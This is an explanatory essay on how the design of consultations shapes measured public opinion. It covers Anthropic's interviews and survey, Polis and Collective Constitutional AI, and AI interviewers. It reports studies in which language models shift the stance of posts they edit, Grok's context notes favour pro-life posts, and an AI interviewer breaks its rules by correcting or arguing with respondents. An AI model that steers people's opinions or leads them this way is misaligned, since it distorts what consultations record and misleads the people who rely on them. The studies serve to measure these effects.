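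There is also a little evidence from the kind of ratings that companies use to train language models. In a pilot for *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to judge how harmful it would be to answer two pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. Average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, though only one of the two differences was statistically significant. The researchers also report that only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is odd because an average shift of 17.7 points would normally require many more people to move that far.

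Larger samples in the same article are a reason to be cautious about the pilot. Ninety people in an existing dataset had rated one of the pilot's pairs, about finding weaknesses in software, and their average ratings for the two versions differed by only 1.1 points. But 22% of them rated the versions more than 30 points apart, so the differences must have gone in both directions and mostly cancelled out. On another pair, about tampering with a nuclear reactor, the averages differed by 15 points. The pilot is at most a hint that rewording can shift such ratings, and it gives little indication of how far.

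### Two Anthropic studies of hopes and fears

While the interviews were under way, Anthropic was also running a conventional survey on similar topics, the Anthropic Public Record. For this survey, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale.

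In the interviews, the most common concerns were unreliability, at 26.7%, and jobs and the economy, at 22.3%. In the survey, they were job loss, cognitive dependency (becoming unable to think for oneself) and misinformation. These three can be set beside the nearest categories from the interviews:

| Concern | Open interviews | List of 20 harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% | 56% |
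| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |

The three concerns rank in the same order in both studies, but the survey percentages are about three to four times as high, as the older experiments on open questions and lists would lead us to expect. Ticking a harm on a list is much easier than thinking of it during a conversation. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average. In the survey, each of the 20 harms worried at least a quarter of respondents, so the average respondent must have marked about six or more.

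The format may also help explain why unreliability came first in the interviews. Chatbot users often run into mistakes, so these come to mind easily. Most interviewees who discussed unreliability had experienced it themselves. Job loss is more often something people expect than something they have seen, and a list reminds them of it.

The two studies differed in much more than format, so they are not a split-ballot experiment. The interviewees were Claude users from 159 countries who chose to take part, while YouGov's sample included people who never use AI. Among Americans who don't use AI, 70% worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it every day at work. Comparing these daily users with the North American interviewees, 24.6% of whom raised jobs or the economy, is fairer and reduces the gap from 42 points to 29. The remaining gap is large, but people who use AI daily at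 work are not the same group as Claude users who agree to an interview.

The scoring rules differed too. Anthropic counted survey respondents as worried if they scored 2 or higher on the five-point scale, where 2 meant "somewhat worried". In the interviews, Claude decided whether someone had voiced a concern, so a mild worry that went unspoken couldn't count. A stricter cut-off in the survey would have narrowed the gap. The scoring rule also affects results within the interviews, where 26.7% of people named unreliability when asked about their concerns, but 37% discussed it substantively at some point in the conversation.

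The interview also differed in question order, asking for positive visions first and then for concerns that would counter them. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two, and that people may have put less effort into the later questions. It argues that the order can't explain everything, because the link between a hope and the matching fear was much stronger on some topics than on others. That is a reasonable point about those links, but it doesn't establish how many concerns people would have raised if the interview had started with them, and the reporter experiment shows that one change of order can affect two questions by different amounts.

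The two studies differ even more on people's hopes. In the survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, from a list of 17. In the interviews, only 9.4% of people had societal transformation as their main wish, a category that includes curing disease along with fighting poverty and climate change. The survey allowed three choices and the interview analysis only one. The interviewer also asked what AI could do to help "in your life", which invites people to talk about their work, time and money. Readers might conclude that people want AI mainly for themselves or mainly for medicine, depending on whether they read only the interviews or only the survey.

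In a later analysis of the interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic similarly warns that its measures rest on what respondents happened to mention, and that structured surveys should confirm them. But the listed options in a structured survey would also influence answers, so its results couldn't simply be treated as correct. To measure how much the format matters, researchers would need a split-ballot experiment that compared an open question with a list and applied the same rule to both for what counts as a concern.

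Wording can also matter in the survey's questions about regulation. Anthropic reports that 71% of Americans want the government involved in "the development and regulation of AI". Because this combines two different things, someone who wants public money for AI research but no new rules could say yes. Anthropic nevertheless describes the result at the top of its report as support for a government role in regulating AI. In questions about eight specific areas, only privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) had a majority in favour of more than a minimal government role.

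Legal liability for harm fell just short of a majority, at 49%. When Anthropic calculated these percentages, the total included people who skipped a question or said "don't know". If a few percent of respondents did so on liability, excluding them would have given that policy a majority too.

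## Which statements people can vote on, and who words them

Before settling the wording of a question, the convener chooses which proposals to put to people. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. If a council's form offers only a choice between closing the high street fully and not closing it, the results will show no support for a weekend closure, even if most residents would prefer one. Better wording of the two options would not reveal that preference.

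Experts often set the agenda even in exercises meant to give the public a say. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes an event on reforming American democracy where the organizers appointed a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the list of proposals. A balanced panel guards against a partisan list, but it can still leave out ideas that neither side of the profession takes seriously. The mathematical theory of voting doesn't help much here, because it has traditionally dealt only with choices among a few predetermined alternatives, as Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Social Choice*. Voting platforms such as Polis try to reduce the convener's control over the agenda by letting participants write statements themselves.

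### How a Polis conversation works

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that develops Polis, writes in the *Introduction* to its methods guide that the tool "both depicts and produces the public will". The most detailed evidence on how it does so is in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which analyzes 119 Polis consultations (or "conversations") with almost 6.9 million votes. The sample includes only conversations whose data Gelauff could find online, and one Slovak organization ran 22 of them, so the percentages may not hold for all uses of Polis.

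The convener opens a conversation with seed statements. The median conversation had 23, and only one conversation had none. By the time the median conversation closed, seeds made up 17.6% of its statements. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of votes on seeds, compared with 17.0% of votes on statements written by participants. This is some evidence against the idea that conveners mainly seed statements that everyone will accept.

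Participants can then add statements of up to 140 characters. Under strict moderation, a new statement appears only after the convener approves it. Under permissive moderation, it appears at once and the convener can remove it later. Of the 115 conversations with a known policy, 59 used strict moderation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* page advises conveners to remove nonsense and irrelevant remarks. Conveners rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements that participants submitted, but a few very large conversations push up that figure. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations short enough for most people to finish and 30% in longer ones. Participants are not told whether their statements were approved or rejected.

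Conveners could reject statements because they dislike the opinions expressed, but Gelauff found little sign of this. Rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes had drawn 9.3 points less agreement than comparable statements, but not clearly more disagreement. Most of the difference came from people passing more often, which suggests that some of these statements were unclear or off topic. The test can't cover the large majority of rejected statements, which conveners rejected before anyone voted.

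Polis shows each participant one statement at a time, and the participant can agree, disagree or pass, but can't choose what comes next. The software draws the next statement at random, with odds proportional to a priority score that Gelauff took from the source code:

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, a is roughly the share of those votes that agree, and p is roughly the share that pass. E is larger for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor makes new statements more likely to appear, and its effect shrinks as votes come in. A statement with no votes yet is about ten times as likely to appear as an evenly divided one with 20 votes.

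Agreement raises a statement's score, but disagreement does not. Suppose 30 residents have voted on each of two statements about the high street and nobody has passed. If 24 agree with one and 6 with the other, and E is the same for both, the popular statement is about 13 times as likely to appear next. If a statement divides the groups, a higher E partly offsets its low agreement. The rule doesn't directly change the percentage who agree with either statement, but fewer people vote on the unpopular one or learn that anyone proposed it.

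Until January 2018, Polis gave all statements equal odds instead of using this rule. A bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from before and after such changes to find out how much the rule matters.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells can be empty. In a Taiwanese conversation about ride-hailing, the average participant voted on only about 5% of the 197 statements, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022). The software compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into two to five groups. As a result, even a public with no real division will normally appear as two camps.

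Gelauff also calculated the number of groups afresh from the final votes, keeping the software's other rules:

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The reported and recalculated numbers of groups matched in 70 of 112 conversations. They can differ because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting, and each update starts from the previous result. The final groups therefore depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. The exported data does not include the earlier steps, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the votes. The recalculated numbers aren't necessarily better, but a convener who announces that the public falls into two camps is reporting one of several defensible results.

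The final report lists the statements that set each group apart and those that every group tends to support. To find the second kind, Polis uses a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree. Suppose the software puts 70 residents in one group and 30 in another. A statement with support from 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one scores 0.36. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although 70 residents agree with it and 75 agree with the first. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but dividing the residents differently could change the ranking.

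*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared three ways to pick the statements that represent a conversation, using a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample. The first was Polis's own method. The second came from voting theory and is meant to cover all perspectives. The third, based on work such as *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024), selects sets of statements that don't contradict one another. Participants consistently felt that the voting-theory method represented their concerns better than Polis's did. Feeling represented doesn't mean the summary is accurate, but the trial shows that people notice which statements an algorithm selects, even when every statement comes from a participant.

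### Can participants set the agenda themselves?

Letting anyone add a missing idea to Polis could address worries about agenda-setting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Participants* page says that people can write statements "to be voted on by all other participants", but Gelauff's data support only part of this.

Only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement. About 45% of their statements received a vote from another person, which is why Gelauff says participants have access to less than half of the statements. A few huge conversations dominate that total, however. In the median conversation, nearly 90% of participants' statements received a vote from at least one other person. Participants can therefore usually get a new idea voted on, and their statements tend to be popular. Among statements with enough votes to judge, 84.2% of those written by participants won majority agreement,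 compared with 70.1% of seed statements.

In the longer conversations, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available at the time, compared with 93% in the shorter ones. But the shorter conversations were often short because the convener had let in few new statements. People cast a similar number of votes in both (a median of 27 in long conversations and 33 in short ones) and spent just under four minutes doing so. With so little time per person, a convener can admit many statements or get nearly everyone to vote on each of them, but will struggle to do both.

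Timing also favours the convener. People can vote on the convener's seed statements from the start, but a participant's statement can reach only those who arrive or return after it is approved. About nine in ten participants never returned for a second session. If the council's email brings in most residents on the first day, a weekend closure suggested by a resident on the third day will reach far fewer people than the council's own proposals did.

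### From public votes to written principles

Conveners sometimes reword participants' ideas as well. Polis doesn't let them edit a statement, but they can reject it and submit their own version. Among the statements that conveners added during a conversation, 9.8% closely resembled an earlier participant statement and 0.2% closely resembled a later one. Replacing rejected statements would produce this pattern, which appeared in 26 of the 70 conversations that Gelauff could check.

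Collective Constitutional AI is an unusually well-documented case of staff turning votes into text. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles for choosing between possible responses. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles in a modified version of Polis. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what the staff did:

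1. They wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. They cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, and rewrote some that were badly phrased.
3. They ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
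4. They merged similar statements by hand.
5. They reworded each result as an instruction, usually beginning "Choose the response that".

The researchers argue that the seeds probably made no material difference, because there were 275 statements and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the seeds more often than other statements. Yet at least eight of the 21 seeds reappear, nearly word for word, in the final principles or in the lists of statements that staff merged to make them. The seed "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" became "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". Participants might well have proposed these ideas anyway, because all eight are hard to object to. But moderators removed duplicates, so they could have removed participants' own versions of ideas that the seeds already expressed. The seeds probably affected the wording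 of the principles more than their content.

The cut-off of 95 ideas was meant to keep the new constitution close to the length and density that Anthropic's training method had handled before. It corresponded to a consensus score of 0.723, only slightly above the median of 0.70, so the cut-off excluded many statements with almost as much support. A target of 80 or 120 ideas would have been equally consistent with the votes.

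Merging similar statements also removed the emphasis that comes from repetition. Huang and colleagues reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution does repeat ideas, and uses the word "harmless" six times. The final rewording turned rules into comparisons. "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" is a prohibition. The corresponding principle favours whichever response is "least likely" to provide information without that confidence, which a model can satisfy with a response that is only somewhat cautious.

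The process required more than majority support. Polis had found two groups, and the product of their agreement rates had to reach 0.723, which requires at least 72% agreement in each. This threshold did not protect smaller minorities within either group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which understates the agreement required.

Two or three people made the merging decisions independently and settled disagreements by consensus. The team published the data and code. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choices could affect how well the principles represent the public, and they recommend testing how much other choices would change the result. Until someone runs those tests, the constitution is best described as one reasonable reading of the votes.

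### When a model edits the statements

A language model can rewrite thousands of statements this way, and conveners have good reasons to want it to. In *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write that large consultations attract many near-identical proposals, which makes it hard for participants to find the ones that interest them. They also describe an experiment in which a model suggested rephrasings to pairs of people chatting about gun control. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people feel better understood.

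Models can also draft new statements for people to vote on, much as AI mediators draft common-ground statements. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), the makers of Polis had Claude summarize a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then write statements likely to win consensus. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) compared Claude's statements with those residents had endorsed. Residents had voted 143 to 4 in favor of the statement that "Too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots". They had also backed statements that named a congested road or called for cheaper internet. Claude's six statements named no road, company or official, and one said that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents never voted on Claude's statements. Many might have agreed with them, but the council would have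 learned little about what to do.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models shift a text's stance when they lightly edit it rather than draft it. They gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, and told them to improve a post, or to turn an argument into one, while preserving the original voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue.

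The edits still shifted opinions in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. A tendency to make every post more forceful wouldn't explain this, because posts for and against would have moved apart and the average would have stayed about the same. The direction of the shift was moderately correlated (0.41) with the models' answers when asked directly for their opinions. On atheism, however, their answers were favourable but their edits tended to make posts less favourable, so a convener can't vet an editing tool just by asking for its opinions.

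Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people on a social network keep reading one another's edited posts. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion and the edited opinions of the people they follow. Let λ be the weight on the original opinion and m the weight an edit leaves on the writer's opinion, with the rest going to a fixed point that the AI treats as neutral. If λ is the same for everyone and connected people influence each other equally, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

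(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.1 and m at 0.9, a single-round shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale grows to about 9.5 points. With λ at 0.5, the shift ends slightly below 2 points because people hold on to their original views. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the editing tool, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

This amplification probably matters less on Polis, where people can't reply to one another and most take part only once. The initial shift is more relevant, since everyone votes on the edited words and the author gets the blame or credit for them. It is unknown how much such edits would change the votes, because the study measured the texts but not how readers responded to them.

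Instructions can change the direction of these shifts. When the researchers added political viewpoints to the prompt, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The conference version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* calls such biases "easily controllable". This control can help a convener keep edits neutral or slant them deliberately.

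The researchers found a real example on the social network X, whose "Explain this post" feature uses the Grok model to add context to people's posts. They recreated the feature and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's comments supported the post's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time and traced the imbalance to the one that told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", as quoted in University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026). Without that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They could run this test because the feature's prompt was public.

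## Interviewer influence when one model interviews everyone

Residents' answers can depend on who asks, even when a council has fixed the question and answer options. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect. In 2009, Linchiat Chang and Jon Krosnick found that Americans were more likely to say the federal government should give African Americans more help when an interviewer asked them than when they answered without one. A year earlier, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau reported that people claimed better grade averages than they had earned. Both results fit social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will look good to others.

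### Human interviewers

Many known interviewer effects occur when questions are about a group the interviewer visibly belongs to. According to *Measuring Support for Women’s Political Leadership*, a study of African surveys, researchers broadly agree that an interviewer's appearance, such as wearing a headscarf, can affect answers about gender equality. The study also cites evidence from African countries that people are more likely to express prejudice against other ethnic groups when the interviewer shares their ethnicity. The level of prejudice measured in a town could therefore depend on who conducts the interviews.

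*The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study in Zambia, describes two of the explanations researchers have given for interviewer influence. The social distance theory holds that people are more at ease, and more honest, with someone like themselves. According to the social desirability theory, people fit their answers to what they think the interviewer wants to hear. The two theories can lead to opposite predictions. A shopkeeper talking to another shopkeeper about closing the high street might speak more frankly than usual, or might exaggerate their opposition out of solidarity.

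Interviewers also influence answers through their follow-up questions, or probes. "Could you tell me more?" lets the resident choose what to talk about. A directive probe, such as "Are you worried about the shops?", brings one consideration to mind, much as an emphasis frame does, and hints at the answer the interviewer expects. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* lists poor probing among the ways interviewers introduce errors, along with misreading questions and inventing interviews. Encouragement carries a similar risk because it can signal approval or disapproval, as Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) note in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*.

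Interviewers can get different results because they interview different people, even if they don't influence the answers. In a national survey of drug use, interviewers who were new to the project recorded more marijuana and cocaine use than experienced ones. One suggested reason is that the experienced interviewers persuaded more non-users to take part, although the researchers doubted that this explained the whole difference. A survey has to assign respondents to interviewers at random to separate differences in who is interviewed from interviewers' effects on what people say.

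### Why more interviews do not remove one interviewer's slant

Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, divide interviewer errors into bias and variance. Bias arises when all interviewers shift answers in the same direction, for example because people overstate their grades to any interviewer. Variance arises when interviewers shift answers in different directions, so the result depends partly on who did the interviews. With enough interviewers, these differences largely cancel out.

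A formula shows how quickly they do. Suppose k interviewers each interview m people, whom the survey has assigned to them at random. Let σ² be the total variance of the answers and ρ the share of it that comes from differences between interviewers. Each answer is then the population average, plus the interviewer's slant (with variance ρσ²), plus everything else (with variance (1 − ρ)σ²). Averaging over the whole survey divides the variance of the slants by the number of interviewers, k, but divides the rest by the number of interviews, km. The variance of the survey's average is therefore

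ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km) = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance that a survey of the same size would have if its interviewers did not differ. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the interviewers increase that variance. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of fully independent interviews that would be equally precise. For 1,000 interviews and an illustrative ρ of 0.02, the results are:

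| Interviewers | Interviews each | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error on a 50% result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.38 | about 725 | ±3.6 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.98 | about 48 | ±14.2 points |

Even with a ρ of 0.02, an interviewer typically shifts the result of a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly by about 7 points up or down. Most of this error cancels out across 50 interviewers, but a single interviewer's shift stays in the result in full. More interviews by the same interviewer hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or 50.

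ρ is hard to estimate precisely. In *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, Groves and Magilavy (1986) examined nine surveys and found that the 30 to 40 interviewers most of them used were too few for stable estimates. Their pooled estimates were somewhat smaller than the effects earlier research had reported. Interviewer effects can still be large relative to other sources of imprecision. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* found that in many countries in the sixth round of the European Social Survey, interviewers affected the precision of results more than the sampling design did.

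The formula treats each interviewer as a random draw from a pool, and ρ describes how much the interviewers in that pool differ. A council that uses one language model is not drawing from a pool, so any slant the model has is a fixed bias of unknown size. It would therefore be a mistake to put a ρ estimated from human interviewers into the formula and conclude that 80,000 interviews by the model are worth only 50. The interviews keep their full value if the model has no slant, but a 5-point slant will put the result off by 5 points whether the council runs 1,000 interviews or 80,000.

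The usual margin of error does not account for the interviewer's influence. For a random sample of 80,000 people, it would be about ±0.35 points no matter how slanted the interviewer was. *The anchoring method*, an article on estimating interviewer effects, points out that ignoring these effects makes standard errors too small even in surveys with many interviewers. Analysts of those surveys can at least compare one interviewer's results with another's, which is impossible when a single model conducts every interview.

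A model's slant could be smaller than a typical human interviewer's, because a text interviewer has no visible race, gender or headscarf and doesn't get tired. Some of its behavior varies at random, such as the wording of its follow-ups, and those effects average out across interviews, but the effects of its training and prompt don't, because every interview shares them.

Researchers could estimate a ρ for language models by randomly assigning people to interviews with different models and prompts. That would measure how much the models differ, but would miss any slant they have in common. If a slant makes support look 5 points higher in every neighbourhood, the differences between neighbourhoods will still be right, as will changes over time if the council keeps the same model and prompt. But an interviewer that adapts to each person may not influence everyone equally.

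### Five versions of one survey

The best evidence on whether an AI interview changes the opinions it is meant to record comes from Austin and colleagues, researchers at Ohio State University, the University of Houston and the survey company CloudResearch. Their experiment on immigration and tariffs, which ran in December 2024, gave each participant one of five versions at random:

| Version | What participants did for each topic |
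| --- | --- |
| Ratings only | Rated the policy |
| Fixed follow-up | Rated the policy, then answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| AI follow-up | Rated the policy, then had an AI interview about it |
| AI first | Answered an open question, had the AI interview, then rated the policy |
| AI only | Answered an open question and had the AI interview |

At the end of the survey, after some unrelated questions, everyone rated both policies, which most people had already rated once. The AI's instructions were to ask at most three follow-up questions, one at a time, and not to lead people. It was also supposed to find out whether they were open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking, but asking about this could itself make them think of the other side.

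People who had the AI interview first were 0.35 points more favourable towards legal status for immigrants (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). This shift is about 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are), which is modest but large enough to matter in a close result. The introduction to the rating question is one reason to doubt that the AI caused the shift. Another is that no group answered a fixed open question before the rating, so putting one's thoughts into words might have had the same effect without any AI.

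The AI follow-up came after the first rating, so its effect appears in the second. Compared with people who only rated the policies, the two follow-up groups changed as follows:

| Outcome | Fixed "why?" question | AI follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who changed their immigration rating | +6 points | +13 points |
| Share who changed their tariff rating | +3 points | +8 points |
| Movement away from the midpoint, immigration | +0.057 | +0.064 |
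| Movement away from the midpoint, tariffs | +0.024 | +0.045 |

All four AI effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the first of the fixed question's four effects was. The last two rows measure polarization in steps on the seven-point scale. The polarization was slight, since a value of 0.064 is equivalent to about six people in every hundred moving one step towards an extreme and nobody else moving. Average opinion may also have moved little even though more people changed their ratings, because people can change in opposite directions.

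On immigration, the fixed question polarized people almost as much as the AI did, which suggests that having to justify an answer was the main cause. Ohio State University's public summary of the study, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), instead attributes the polarization to talking to the AI. The AI seems to have had more effect on how many people changed their ratings at all, but the number of questions could explain some of that difference, since the AI could ask several and the fixed version asked only one. A fairer test would give people three fixed follow-ups.

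The AI interviews added 0.75 reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs, and people wrote more than twice as much as they did for the fixed question. But the reasons people gave depended on whether the interview came before or after the rating. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production when the interview followed the rating, and protecting jobs when the interview came first. The two groups differed clearly on about nine (22%) of the 41 reasons that Austin and colleagues tracked, when chance alone would produce about two. A convener that publishes a list of the public's main reasons could therefore get a different list by moving the rating question.

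The researchers took their list of reasons from interviews in the AI follow-up group, so the list may miss reasons that only the other groups gave. A model drafted the list, and the researchers found that the model described the reasons well but estimated poorly how common they were.

The AI interviewer broke its prompt's rules in about half of the interviews. Nearly all of these violations were double questions, such as asking what someone thinks and how strongly they feel in the same message. A little over 60% of people who got a double question answered both parts. It is more worrying when an interviewer corrects respondents or argues with them. A model that checked the transcripts flagged the interviewer for correcting the respondent in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back on their opinion in about 5%. The researchers found on closer review that many of the pushback flags were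 for harmless messages, such as requests for an example.

There is little sign that some kinds of people were more susceptible than others. Austin and colleagues made 588 comparisons between subgroups, covering education, party, personality and much else, and 22 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 29.

### What kind of follow-up to ask

A convener who tells a model to "ask follow-up questions" hasn't specified what kind. Jacobsen and colleagues compared four kinds in chatbot interviews about stress caused by technology. The chatbot asked some people to describe a situation in detail, some to give a recent example, some to clarify what they meant and some to explain why they thought so. Answers to "why" questions were less relevant, specific and clear than answers to requests for an example. The experiment had only 16 people per group and a topic far from politics,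 so it is weak evidence about public consultations, but it casts doubt on the assumption that asking "why?" is the natural way to get a better answer.

The kind of follow-up question also affects what the transcripts contain. Residents asked why they oppose closing the high street will probably give general arguments about trade or access, while those asked for an example will tell stories about a delivery or a trip to the chemist. Asking for an example can also presuppose that there is one, as the question "Can you tell me about a time" does in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users. When a model chooses its own follow-ups, the mix of arguments and anecdotes in the final report partly depends on which kind of question it tends to ask.

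Another common follow-up is to summarize someone's answer and ask whether the summary is right. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 1,800 Americans. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupations. One group got standard questions. In a second group, a chatbot sorted people's open answers into categories and asked them to confirm its choice. In a third, it asked them to elaborate.

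Respondents accepted 92 to 96% of the categories that the chatbot proposed. Human coders, who judged samples of 100 answers to each question, agreed with the chatbot's categories only 61 to 91% of the time. The gap was widest for news sources, where respondents accepted 93% and the coders 61%. Some of the disagreement may be coder error, since respondents know better than a coder what they meant. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to 10 to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues conclude that many people simply said yes, as they do to statements in ordinary surveys.

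If a resident mentions parking, deliveries and a struggling bakery, and the model replies "So your main concern is trade?", the resident will probably agree. The transcript will then seem to show the resident stating a clear priority, although the model supplied it. This could also matter in Anthropic's interviews, where the model usually summed up the previous answer before asking the next question.

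Asking for more detail had fewer drawbacks. Answers about the country's problems and the economy became more specific and included more explanations, and the first such probe raised dropout by only 2 to 3 points. However, the chatbot followed up on at least 96% of answers to every question, including many that were already clear. It was built on GPT-3, and today's much newer models may sort answers more accurately. Better models would not necessarily reduce the tendency to say yes, because it comes from the respondents.

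### Voice interviews and candour

An interviewer can affect a study's results by influencing who stays in it, even before it influences what they say. In the German migration study, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people to a voice interview, a typed interview or a choice between the two, but only 571 cases were usable. The researchers couldn't match about a quarter of participants to their survey answers, and many others didn't finish, especially among those who had to use voice. Most people who could choose preferred to type.

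People who spoke produced about 609 words on average, compared with 300 for those who typed. If an analysis counts passages of text instead of people, those who say more have more influence on the result. Wuttke and colleagues count topics this way. They report, for example, that humanitarian concerns made up 12% of passages from supporters of Die Linke, a left-wing party, and 1% from supporters of the far-right AfD. Differences in how much each person said are unlikely to explain so large a contrast, but they could explain smaller ones between groups.

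The participants rated the AI as polite, clear and impartial, and fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behavior. This is good evidence that they found it acceptable, but it doesn't show that their opinions stayed the same. Everyone was interviewed before answering the standard questionnaire, so there is no uninterviewed group to compare them with. Since an AI interview seems to have moved immigration ratings in the American experiment, the German questionnaire results might also have been somewhat different without the interview.

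*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on voice interviewers and concludes that people may be more forthcoming on sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. Three of the paper's four authors work for a research company, but this finding comes from years of survey research that predates language models. Whether it applies to chatbots is less certain. In one study the paper cites, people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot, but their answers also showed slightly more social desirability bias. Making a machine friendlier may bring back some of the problems of a human interviewer.

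A synthetic voice could bring back other interviewer effects. Listeners can hear an accent and usually guess a gender, and developers can choose a different voice for each call, perhaps to match the respondent. Tirumala and colleagues found no experiments on this, but expect effects similar to those of changing the human interviewer. Speech recognition also introduces errors. The best systems get about 5% of English words wrong, or about 11% when transcribing in real time, and strong accents can raise the rate. People with strong accents may therefore get more follow-up questions about things they didn't say.

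Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, ran AI interviews with 422 French voters a week before the 2024 parliamentary election. Some of those who preferred the AI to a human interviewer said this was because it did not judge them. Their explanation is plausible and encouraging, but it doesn't show that they told the AI anything they would have kept from a person.

People may also care about which organization is using the model to interview them. Interviewers' links to government agencies can affect how willing people are to report drug use, according to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*. A council's chatbot could have a similar effect because it carries the council's name. Similarly, when Anthropic's model asked Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, some may have been polite about AI because the company asking makes it.

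### Conversations that discuss or argue a policy

Tests in which a model discusses a policy or tries to change people's minds give a rough upper bound on how far an AI interview might move opinions. The model in these tests supplies information and arguments, while a neutral interviewer would only ask for them. The results show what could happen if an interviewer began to debate, either unintentionally or because a convener designed it to.

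In the mildest of these tests, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models about one of 65 policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The models had only minimal instructions to act as a discussion partner. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on US political issues and 1.30 on rules for chatbots. These averages ignore the direction of the change and include people who would have answered differently the second time anyway, so they overstate how far the models moved average opinion.

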